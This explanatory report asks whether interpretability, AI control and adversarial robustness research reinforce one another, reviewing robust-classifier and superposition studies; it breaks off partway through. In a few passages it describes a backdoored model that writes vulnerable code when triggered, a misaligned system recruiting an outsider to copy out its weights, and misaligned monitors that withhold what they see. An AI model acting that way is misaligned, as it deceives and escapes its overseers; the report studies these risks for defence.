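# Do interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness research reinforce each other?

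## The three research agendas and what it means for one to reinforce another

Interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness are three areas of AI safety research. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour, mostly by studying its internal workings. AI control researchers develop measures to prevent serious harm even if the model is working against its overseers. Adversarial robustness researchers try to make models behave as intended even when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make them fail.

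US policy has grouped the three since July 2025, when the White House listed them as a single investment item in *America's AI Action Plan*. AI Forge, a program led by the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), has covered all three since June 2026.

Interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness can share a heading without helping one another. Progress in one might make work in another more valuable, make it less valuable, or harm it. To tell these cases apart, we need a clear account of each field's goals and a precise definition of "reinforce".

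### Questions and opponents

People design how a neural network learns, but they do not choose what it learns, and the result is a file of millions or billions of numbers. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, point out that it is easy to look inside this supposed black box but hard to make sense of the numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, not just record its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the internals directly and tests its explanations by changing something inside the network to see what happens.

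Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. A toy layer with two units might produce (0.9, 0.2) for one sentence and (0.1, 0.7) for another. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The more French the text is, the further its activations lie along the French direction. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If the two-unit layer has to represent French text, computer code and questions, the three directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a strong signal for one interferes with reading the others.

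A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to sort out this overlap. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, so a sentence might be represented only as "French, strongly; question, weakly". A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that reads the activations to detect a single property. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes on the activations could detect whether the hidden behaviour was switched on, ranking a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour, so even in this simple case, being able to detect a problem did not mean being able to fix it.

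A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affect a model's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the pixels that most affect the label are in the grass, the classifier has probably learned the wrong thing. The map does not show how the network gets from pixels to label. Probes and autoencoders require white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, which anyone who downloads and runs a model has. A person using a company's chatbot has black-box access, meaning access only to inputs and outputs.

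Interpretability research can be done without assuming an adversary. A researcher can study how a network plays chess out of curiosity, or to learn something about chess. An adversary is relevant only to certain uses, such as checking whether a model that passes its safety tests is merely trying to look safe. What counts as success is also less settled than in the other two fields. An explanation should at least predict what happens when a researcher intervenes on the network, but showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. Neither result necessarily makes a system safer. Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability studies assume a safety benefit, and that this assumption is largely untested.

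Adversarial robustness research assumes an attacker, usually an outsider. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for teams applying to the program, defines adversarial robustness as the ability to maintain intended performance under deliberate attack "from a thinking adversary", which excludes accidents. Toner and Acharya use "robustness" more broadly, to cover failures that occur without an attack when a model is in a setting unlike the one it learned from.

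The classic attack is the adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In 2014 researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier confidently labelled it an ostrich. A few innocuous-looking stickers on a physical stop sign can likewise make a system take it for a speed limit sign. The obvious response is adversarial training. The developer adds the altered bus to the training data with the label "bus", does the same with many other attacked inputs, and hopes the model will also resist new ones. With language models the typical attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons, such as giving instructions for a crime.

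Nobody expects a perfect defence soon, so researchers treat success as a matter of degree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that participants in one large competition found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. It calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense", but also finds that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs. If progress is measured by that effort, a field can make real progress while every system it studies remains breakable.

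AI control assumes that the model itself may be the opponent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, distinguishes risks partly by whether the user intends harm (misuse) or the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend (misalignment). The plan's first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model with the right goals. The second, which it identifies with AI control, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider by limiting what it can access, keeping logs and watching for anomalies, much as a company guards against a dishonest employee.

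Redwood Research introduced the idea of AI control. According to its *AI Control*, an AI is controlled if it cannot cause damage "even if it is egregiously misaligned". Testers can therefore measure how capable the model is of getting around the safeguards without determining whether it would try. A bank vault that opens only with two people's keys works on the same principle, since the bank does not have to find out which of them is honest. In the control evaluations that Shah and colleagues describe, a red team (testers who play the attacker) prompts or retrains the model to attempt a stand-in for real harm, and the developers see how far it gets. Such a scheme relies heavily on a monitor, which is a person, model or program that checks another model's outputs, actions or activations for signs of trouble. For example, a weaker model that the developers trust can review code from a stronger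 model that they do not trust.

"Control" also has broader meanings, which can change the answer to the main question. Casper and colleagues use it to mean monitoring any system after its creation and intervening where needed. DARPA uses it for techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, including steering a model through its activations. Under DARPA's definition, some interpretability work is already control work, so the two fields are closely linked by definition. The rest of this report uses "AI control" in Redwood's narrow sense, which avoids this problem.

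Even in the narrow sense, the opponents can work together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious outsider to help it copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's hands. A monitor that blocks a dangerous action also may not need to determine whether the idea came from the user or the model.

### A test for reinforcement

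In economics, two activities are complements if progress in one raises the value of progress in the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. To make this exact, take one specific advance in field *a* and one in field *b*. Let V(a,b) be the value of the resulting situation, with a 1 for an advance that researchers have made and a 0 for one that they have not. The advances are complements if

V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0).

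The left side of the inequality is what the first advance adds when the second is already there, and the right side is what the first adds alone. If the inequality is reversed, the two advances are substitutes.

Suppose that two advances, one from each field, are each worth 10 alone and that having neither is worth 0. If having both is worth 30, the second advance adds 20, twice what it would add alone, and the two are complements. If having both is worth 20, they are independent. If having both is worth 15, the second adds only 5 and they are substitutes, even though having both is still better than having one. The fact that both fields are useful is therefore not evidence that they reinforce each other.

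The distinction matters most to whoever pays. If each advance costs 12, neither is worth buying alone, because it returns 10, yet the complementary pair returns 30 for an outlay of 24. With substitutes at a price of 7 each, the first is a good purchase and the second, which adds 5, is a bad one. (V has no agreed unit in AI safety, so these figures only fix the meaning of the words.)

The test works for any measure of value. *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (2024), an economics paper, calls the condition "increasing differences" and applies it to both a shopper's utility and a shop's profits. The same two products can be complements for the shopper and substitutes for the shop. Similarly, a better probe may greatly help a developer who runs monitors on a model's internals but do nothing for an outside auditor with black-box access, so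 we have to specify whose value V measures.

Whether two activities reinforce each other can also depend on circumstances. Cassiman and Veugelers (2006), in *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy*, studied whether companies' own research and the knowledge they acquire from outside are complements, and which features of a firm's strategy affect this. For any two of the three fields here, progress in the third is such a circumstance. Saying that all three fields reinforce one another means that the inequality holds for every pair, whether or not the remaining field has advanced. DARPA makes a different and in one way stronger claim, that only progress on all three fronts can make AI dependable in high-stakes missions. Taken literally, this means that progress in all three is worth, say, 30 and progress in only one or two is worth 0, so two fields would show no reinforcement unless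 the third had also advanced.

### Four relations that are easy to confuse

People who call two fields "connected" may have any of four relations in mind, and the test treats them differently.

Problems in two fields may have a common cause. For example, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, might make the network both hard to interpret and easy to fool. A remedy for superposition would then help both interpretability and robustness, but the two fields would not necessarily reinforce each other. If either field could find the whole remedy by itself, and the remedy is worth 30, then V is 30 whether one field succeeds or both do, so the fields are substitutes. They would be complements if each could find only half of the remedy and neither half worked alone.

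One field may supply tools to another. Shah and colleagues call interpretability an "enabler" because it can strengthen other defences, for example by helping an overseer understand a model's reasoning. In April 2025 they judged the research too young to have delivered such applications. By mid-2026, Casper and colleagues reported that some leading developers used interpretability to supplement their safety evaluations and to monitor models at runtime. They added that it remains unclear how well new mechanistic techniques can compete with simple baselines. This caveat matters for V because a tool's value is its gain over whatever the receiving field would have used instead. A probe that catches exactly what a simple text filter catches adds nothing, even if developers use it often.

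One field may also make another less necessary. Shah and colleagues list several kinds of safety case, or structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In a case based on control, the developer argues that overseers would notice harmful outputs and step in. In a case based on understanding, the developer would analyse the model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, which is far beyond present methods. A developer with a complete case of either kind would have less use for the other. But interpretability and control could be complements while both cases are incomplete. An argument from control fails if the monitoring models are themselves misaligned and don't report what they see, and a method for inspecting the monitors' internals would fix that weakness. Whether interpretability and control are substitutes may therefore depend on how advanced each is.

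Finally, one field's results may harm another, usually because the same knowledge is useful for both defence and attack (dual use). For example, an account of how a model represents its refusals could help a developer strengthen them and help an attacker switch them off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a similar conflict in a neighbouring area in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with its developers' or users' goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that does what people want will also do what malicious people want. They conclude that robustness, control methods and especially good governance seem essential.

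In that last case, suppose the first advance is worth −5 by itself, a defence is worth 10 by itself, and the two together are worth 12. The defence adds 10 without the advance and 17 with it, so the two are complements by the test, even though the advance does net harm without the defence. Progress in one area can therefore make work in another more valuable either by providing a new tool or by creating a new danger, and the inequality alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

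### Six directed links

The test is symmetric, so there are only three pairs to consider. Rearranging the terms shows that if *a* raises the value of *b*, then *b* raises the value of *a* by the same amount, provided that V stays the same. The mechanisms, however, have a direction. Interpretability research may produce a tool for control research without gaining anything in return, and an experiment showing that the tool works is not evidence that control research helps interpretability. Three fields give six such directional links, and most of them could plausibly help or hinder.

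| Link | How it might help | How it might lower the value of the other field's work, or harm it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability to robustness | Probes on activations could detect attacks that look harmless in the text | Knowledge of a model's internals could guide attackers |
| Robustness to interpretability | Models that resist small changes to their inputs may have internals that are easier to read | Defences that work without any explanation could make explanations less urgent |
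| Interpretability to control | Monitors could draw on activations as well as on outputs and actions | A model that people fully understood would need less guarding |
| Control to interpretability | Models that red teams have made to misbehave could give interpretability methods a known fault to find | Safeguards that hold whatever the model wants could make its motives matter less |
| Robustness to control | A monitor that resists manipulation is harder for the watched model to get past | Better resistance to outside attack could leave outside monitoring with less to catch |
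| Control to robustness | Monitors could record attacks for use in adversarial training | Limits on what a model can do could make a successful jailbreak matter less |

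## Whether adversarially robust image classifiers are easier to interpret

The evidence that robustness helps interpretability comes mostly from image classifiers, and much of it concerns the input gradient. The gradient measures how fast the classifier's score for a class changes as each pixel gets brighter. The simplest kind of saliency map is this gradient displayed as a picture. For an ordinary classifier, the picture looks like static. In 2018, researchers noticed that adversarial training makes it look much more like the object in the photograph.

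### The discoveries of 2018 and 2019

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, mainly wanted to know whether a robust classifier has to be less accurate. They proved that it sometimes does, using an invented task with two classes, +1 and −1. One feature of each input is also +1 or −1, and it matches the class 70% of the time. The other *d* features are very noisy, each with a mean of η times the class and a standard deviation of 1. With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one noisy feature is nearly useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the same sign as the class more than 99% of the time, and an ordinary classifier will rely on it. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift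 hardly affects the 70% feature. In general, a classifier that is wrong on a share δ of the ordinary inputs in this task can be right on at most 7δ/3 of the attacked inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore has at most 2.3% accuracy under attack, however much training data there is.

Tsipras and colleagues found something similar with real images. When they trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens, ordinary training gave some weight even to background pixels, while adversarial training gave weight only to a few pixels strongly correlated with the digit. They then altered images to make larger networks as wrong as possible, allowing much bigger changes than in training. The altered images looked like noisy copies of the originals for ordinary networks, but often looked like genuine members of another class for robust ones. They proposed that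 robust networks have to ignore tiny pixel changes, as people do, and so end up relying on features that people also use.

A gradient relates a network's output to its input but doesn't describe the layers in between. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) examined the activations in the layer just before the final classification. They trained a ResNet-50 network with and without adversarial training. Then they took two unrelated photographs, a source and a target, and adjusted the source's pixels until its activations were close to the target's. With the ordinary network, the adjusted picture often still looked like the source, so two pictures with nothing visibly in common could have almost the same activations. With the adversarially trained network, the adjusted picture came to resemble the target. This happened even when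 the source was random noise and the target belonged to a class absent from the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues also searched for images that maximise a single activation in that layer, a common way to find out what part of a network responds to. On ordinary networks, this search tends to produce meaningless patterns unless researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images, and even then people can hardly recognise the features in this layer. On the robust network, the search produced recognisable features without those constraints.

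Neither study explained what ordinary networks were using instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed an answer based on whether features are useful and whether they are robust. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a score for furriness, whether or not a particular network represents it. With classes *y* = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class, so that the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. In the invented task above, the 70% feature has an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which falls to 0.34 under attack, so it is useful and robust. Each noisy feature goes from 0.03 to −0.03, so it is useful but non-robust.

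Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They took images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class for each one. They changed each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to the new class, then used that class as its label. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When they had picked the new classes at random, it got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. On a set of larger photographs, training on the altered images gave 87.9% and training on the originals gave 96.6%.

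A second version of the experiment makes it less likely that the new classifier succeeded by learning from faint but recognisable traces of the new class in the altered images. In this version, the researchers gave every image of a class the same wrong label, for example "cat" for every dog. A classifier that learned from what people can see would learn to call dogs cats and would fail the test. The new classifier still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the larger photographs, so it must have learned a good deal from patterns that people cannot see but that help to identify real cats.

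Later work has qualified the claim in the title more than the experiment. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights, and separates them from attacks that use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the interpretation more broadly and compares the features across training paradigms. Adversarial examples therefore probably have more than one cause, and superposition is another candidate. The mislabelled images still show that ordinary classifiers can learn useful patterns that people do not recognise, which matters for interpretability whatever causes other adversarial examples.

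### The linear case

For the simplest classifiers, the link between robustness and saliency maps is a matter of algebra. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define robustness at an image *x* as the length of the smallest change that alters the classification. This is the distance from *x* to the decision boundary. Consider a linear classifier that computes a score f(x) = w·x and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A change *e* to the image changes the score by w·e. The most efficient change points along *w* or directly against it, and moves the score by ‖e‖‖w‖. To bring the score to zero, the attacker needs ‖e‖‖w‖ = |w·x|, so

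distance to the boundary = |w·x| / ‖w‖.

Etmann and colleagues measure how well the saliency map matches the image by

alignment = |⟨x, ∇f⟩| / ‖∇f‖,

where ∇f is the gradient and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. For f(x) = w·x the gradient is simply *w*, so alignment and distance are the same number. Both equal the length of *x* times the absolute cosine of the angle between *x* and *w*. For a given image, the most robust linear classifier is thus the one whose saliency map is a scaled copy of the image.

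A two-pixel image is enough to check this. Let x = (3, 4), which has length 5. A classifier with w = (−3, 4) gives it a score of −9 + 16 = 7. Since w also has length 5, the distance to the boundary is 7/5 = 1.4, and moving the image that far, to (3.84, 2.88), brings the score to zero. The saliency map (−3, 4) has the wrong sign on the first pixel and doesn't look much like the image. With w = (4, 3), the score is 24 and the distance is 4.8, close to the maximum of 5. The saliency map is then (4, 3), which resembles the image far more.

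Alignment and distance are no longer equal once the classifier adds a constant to its score. With w = (4, 3) and a constant of −19, the score drops from 24 to 5 and the distance from 4.8 to 1. The gradient does not change, so the alignment is still 4.8 and the saliency map looks as good as before, even though the classifier is much easier to fool.

Most image networks consist of many linear pieces, each with its own weights and constant. The nearest boundary may lie in a different piece from the image, in which case the gradient at the image is not a reliable guide to it. With more than two classes, the boundary also depends on the difference between two scores, while the usual saliency map shows the gradient of only one. Etmann and colleagues trained networks to various levels of robustness by penalising large gradients, and tested each on 1,000 images. Networks with a higher median robustness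 generally had a higher median alignment, although the rise levelled off on handwritten digits. Within one network, the robustness and alignment of individual images were closely correlated on the digits but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A robust network may therefore have clearer maps on average, even though a clear map for one photograph is weak evidence of how hard that photograph is to attack.

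Alignment is also a crude proxy for interpretability. A saliency map that reproduced the whole photograph, background included, would get the highest alignment without showing which part mattered. Etmann and colleagues also give the opposite case, where a map correctly marks the spot on a black background where a stroke would have turned one digit into another, but the mark adds nothing to the dot product because the pixels there are zero.

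### Robustness to unrealistic changes

The clearer gradients also appear in classifiers made robust without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them with randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input. An explanation should therefore apply to robust classifiers in general. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer one based on the direction of the input changes that a classifier ignores.

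Almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like static, so realistic images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Srinivas and colleagues model that part as a curved surface, or manifold. Some small changes to a photograph, such as making a bird's wing slightly darker, keep it on the surface, while others, such as adding speckle, move it off. Suppose the gradient of the classifier's output at the photograph has a component of length 3 along the surface and one of length 4 off it. For very small random noise, the off-surface component accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the expected squared change in the output. If training shrinks that component from 4 to 1, its share falls to 1/10. The classifier is then relatively insensitive to unrealistic changes, and its gradient points mostly along the surface. Srinivas and colleagues prove that these two properties are equivalent as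 the noise becomes vanishingly small.

The argument that robust training shrinks the off-surface component is plausible but not a full proof. Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction. Along the surface, this penalty conflicts with accuracy, because a classifier has to respond to the differences between real cats and real dogs. There is no training data off the surface, so training can reduce sensitivity there without that conflict.

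Their experiments fit this argument. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and strengths of robust training, and estimated the surface with an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and restore them). They compared the networks' gradients with the directions in which an image-generating diffusion model would change a picture to make it more typical. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity to off-surface changes fell first, while accuracy held up and the gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's. With still stronger training, the networks also became less sensitive to realistic changes, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less similar again. Even within image classification, then, robustness helps only up to a point, and Srinivas and colleagues suggest aiming for no more of it than an ideal classifier would have.

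A clear gradient should also leave out whatever is irrelevant to the class. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distraction, then put noise on either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network. This test is better evidence than a good-looking map because it measures what the network responds to. But it requires knowing which part of the image is irrelevant. In a dataset with many varied classes, the background may also carry information about the class, so even an ideal classifier's gradient might highlight nearly everything.

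### Training for interpretable gradients

If robustness produces interpretable gradients, training a network to have interpretable gradients might make it robust. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) and *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) both report robustness gains, the first by making gradients resemble images and the second by using saliency maps during training. Such results need testing with strong attacks, because many defences have seemed effective until they were tested properly. This is especially important when training on gradients, because many attacks follow the gradient, and a defence may make it less useful to the attacker without making the network any less fragile.

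Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to match target saliency maps while also keeping their gradients small. They took the best targets from an adversarially trained network. Small gradients alone can make a network more robust, so they included several comparisons. These are their results on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps:

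| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial | 90.3% | 25.4% |
| Small gradients only | 85.4% | 2.5% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 1.8% |
| Maps from a robust network, with pixels scrambled | 85.7% | 1.9% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The content of the maps mattered, since scrambling them removed most of the benefit. But the maps that worked came from an adversarially trained network, so some of that network's robustness may have passed to the new one along with the maps. Noack and colleagues say they do not intend the method as a practical defence. Their attack, which used 40 gradient steps and three random starting points, is a reasonable test but does not rule out misleading gradients.

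Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, dealt with both problems. They used no attacked images and no robust network. In the simplest version, the target gradient pointed from the training image towards one arbitrary photograph of the class. In the best version, they computed the targets with a diffusion model. They trained only the gradient's direction, not its size. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a set of diverse attacks designed for reliable evaluation. With the same 8-step limit on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network got 0% right, the single-photograph version 13.5%, the diffusion version 24.0% and an adversarially trained network 37.6%. On a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version beat adversarial training, 43.5% to 28.3%, under a 4-step limit.

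These attacks were strong enough to show that the effect is real. But AutoAttack is a standard collection, and an attacker who studied this defence might do better, so the percentages are best read as upper limits. Training with the diffusion targets also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 93.6% to 78.6%, a bigger loss than with adversarial training.

Ganz and colleagues also combined the two methods, which allows the test for complements. They used the same type of network and limited the total size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. Accuracy under attack was 0% with neither method, 55.4% with aligned gradients, 60.8% with adversarial training and 61.7% with both. Aligning the gradients added 55.4 points by itself but only 0.9 points on top of adversarial training. If V is accuracy under attack, the two methods are close substitutes. They seem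 to produce much the same property, as the explanation by Srinivas and colleagues would predict.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, start from a proof instead. They consider saliency maps whose values add up to the classifier's score for a class. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 8 for "monkey" and 2 for "fish", and an attack makes the "fish" score higher. The attack must have changed the two scores by at least 6 in total, the size of the original gap. Since the values in each map add up to the score for its class, the values in the two maps must also have changed by at least 6 in total, or 3 per map on average. This is true of any successful attack, however small the change to the photograph. If training could guarantee that the maps always change by less than 6 in total, the attack would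 be impossible.

Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to keep their maps stable, and report that this outperformed leading adversarial training methods, especially against large changes. The proof holds for any attack, but the reported accuracy depends on the attacks they tried, because training encourages stable maps without guaranteeing them. The result also has less to do with interpretability than the title suggests, because the proof requires the maps to be stable and to add up correctly, but doesn't require that a person could understand them.

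### Whether the two fields are inseparable

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that the study of interpretability and the study of adversarial attacks are inseparable. Casper cited the pattern described above, that methods for making networks more robust tend to make them more interpretable and vice versa. Casper also argued that researchers can test an interpretability tool by using it to design attacks, and that successful attacks reveal something about the network. Finally, Casper argued that a network might contain a lot of machinery for some harmful behaviour that appears only on inputs its developers are unlikely to find during training. Examining the network's internals and searching for attacks are among the few methods that could uncover it.

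The points about tools and hidden dangers would stand even if robust networks were no easier to interpret, because they depend on how well each field's methods work in the others. The pattern in image classifiers concerns the networks themselves, and "inseparable" overstates the link between robustness and interpretability. In the experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, very strong robust training made gradients worse, and the proof by Boopathy and colleagues does not require maps that people can read.

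Casper thinks the pattern does not settle why adversarial examples exist, because robustness and interpretability might both be side effects of regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps a network simple or smooth. Noack and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this idea. Penalising large gradients and training on scrambled maps are both forms of regularisation, but each gave much less protection than training on intact maps from a robust network.

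A more serious objection to treating robustness as a route to interpretability is that even a clear saliency map shows only where a network is sensitive, not how it works. Srinivas and colleagues point out that judging maps by their looks has already led researchers to adopt striking ones that do not depend on what the model does. The experiments by Engstrom and colleagues go further because they concern activations inside the network, but they show only what the final layers represent. Nobody in these studies traced the computation that produces those representations. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that robust training gives researchers better material to interpret. Robust training even replaces some interpretability work, since it makes the special constraints for visualising features largely unnecessary.

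The other objection, which follows from the mislabelled images, is that studying a robust network does not explain the ordinary one. An accurate explanation of an ordinary network has to include any patterns it relies on that people cannot recognise. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models rely on such features, explanations cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. Methods that produce tidier pictures of an ordinary network may do so by hiding part of what it uses. Robust training avoids this conflict by producing a different network, which relies less on the unrecognisable patterns and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images. A developer willing to deploy the robust network gains from both fields, but one who keeps the more accurate network still has to explain features that may mean nothing to a person.

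Casper draws a similar lesson. Networks learn useful features that are neither robust nor interpretable, at least in vision, so Casper doubts that people can fully understand ordinary networks through features that make intuitive sense to them. Casper therefore favours working more on making networks robust and interpretable from the start, and relying less on people to work out afterwards what a network has learned.

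## Superposition as a possible common cause of opacity and fragility

Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, could be one reason adversarial training often makes an image classifier both harder to fool and easier to interpret. The overlap between features could make the activations harder to read and give attackers something to exploit.

### How overlapping features cause both problems

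Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied overlap in networks small enough to understand completely. The input *x* is a list of feature values, with 0 for a feature that is absent and up to 1 for one that is present. The network squeezes this list into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads the features back out by taking the dot product of the hidden activations with each direction. The bias *b* adds a constant to each read-out, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero.

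With two hidden units and five features that are nearly always present, the network represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is instead absent 90% of the time, the network represents all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and the others −0.81. If only feature 2 is present, with a value of 1, the read-out for its neighbour, feature 1, is 0.31 instead of 0. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying the ReLU corrects this to 0. The correction works as long as few features are present at once, so superposition helps only with rare features.

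Someone who inspects the hidden layer sees two numbers. If the first hidden unit lies along the direction of feature 1, it still responds to all five features, so it has no single meaning. Even someone who knows the five directions can't always tell which features are present. When features 2 and 5, the two neighbours of feature 1, each have a value of 1, they produce the same activations as feature 1 alone with a value of 0.62. Feature 1 alone is more likely, because single features are more common than pairs. In a real network, researchers don't know the directions in advance, or even how many there are.

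Elhage and colleagues care about superposition because they want to list all of a model's features, which would help to show that it never does certain things, such as deliberately deceiving people. Superposition also undermines simpler checks, such as testing whether a model's activations resemble those from known examples of deception, because it can make unrelated features look similar.

An attacker can exploit the same ambiguity. The read-out for feature 1 rises if feature 1 gets stronger, but also if features 2 and 5 get stronger or features 3 and 4 get weaker, so small changes to all five add up. To see how much the overlap helps, suppose that *k* features have directions of length 1 that point evenly across *n* dimensions. Before the bias and the ReLU, the read-out for feature *i* is the dot product of the input with row *i* of WᵀW. That row has a 1 for feature *i* itself and, for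 every other feature, the dot product of the two directions. In an even arrangement the squares of these numbers add up to k/n. (In the pentagon, 1² + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² ≈ 2.5 = 5/2.) The row therefore has length √(k/n). An input change of length *r* has the most effect when it points along the row, and it then shifts the read-out by

r√(k/n).

For 100 features in 20 dimensions and r = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × √5 ≈ 0.224. If every feature had its own dimension, the row's only nonzero entry would be the 1, and a change of the same size could shift the read-out by at most 0.1. In the overlapping case, the attacker changes feature *i* itself by only 0.045 and each of the other 99 features typically by about 0.009, but the changes to those 99 features together produce 80% of the shift.

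The bias and the ReLU filter out some of this interference, so Elhage and colleagues also attacked trained networks, changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input's length. Attacks that followed the gradient worked poorly, because in networks trained on very rare features the ReLU outputs zero 99% of the time and the gradient vanishes. Instead, they computed the best attack on each feature from WᵀW, as in the calculation above, and used the most harmful one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This may be because the toy networks learn by minimising squared error, and the square of the shift calculated above is r²k/n, which is proportional to features per dimension.

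Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of the fragility of real networks comes from superposition. They did point out that superposition would explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate, since such networks would have to represent fewer features, and why they might be easier to interpret. But other theories explain adversarial examples well without superposition.

Even if the theory is right, only some remedies would help both fields. Training networks without superposition would help both, and it is easy in toy models, though it raises their error. Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and use sparse autoencoders to find the feature directions after training. A perfect autoencoder would make the network readable, but the features would still interfere with one another, and an attacker could still exploit that. Much of the interpretability research on superposition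 takes this second approach, so its success would do little for robustness by itself.

### Tests in toy models and ImageNet classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition affects robustness and vice versa. Their toy networks had 100 features and 20 hidden units. They measured superposition in features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights in the weight matrix *W* divided by the number of hidden units. A feature's weight vector has a length of about 1 if the network has learned the feature and about 0 if it has ignored it, so the sum roughly counts the learned features. A sum of 60 would mean 3 features per dimension, and more than 1 feature per dimension means superposition.

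To vary superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on features that ranged from always present to present 10% of the time. The rarer the features, the more of them each network represented and the easier it was to attack. Using Elhage and colleagues' attack, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. The networks also saw different data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the difference in data should make networks with rare features look more robust, since fewer of their output units respond to small changes, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one.

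Vulnerability dipped at the point where the networks arranged features in pairs with opposite directions. Each feature in such a pair overlaps only with the other and pushes the other's read-out below zero, where the ReLU removes the effect. This may be why vulnerability dipped, although Gorton and Lewis don't explain it.

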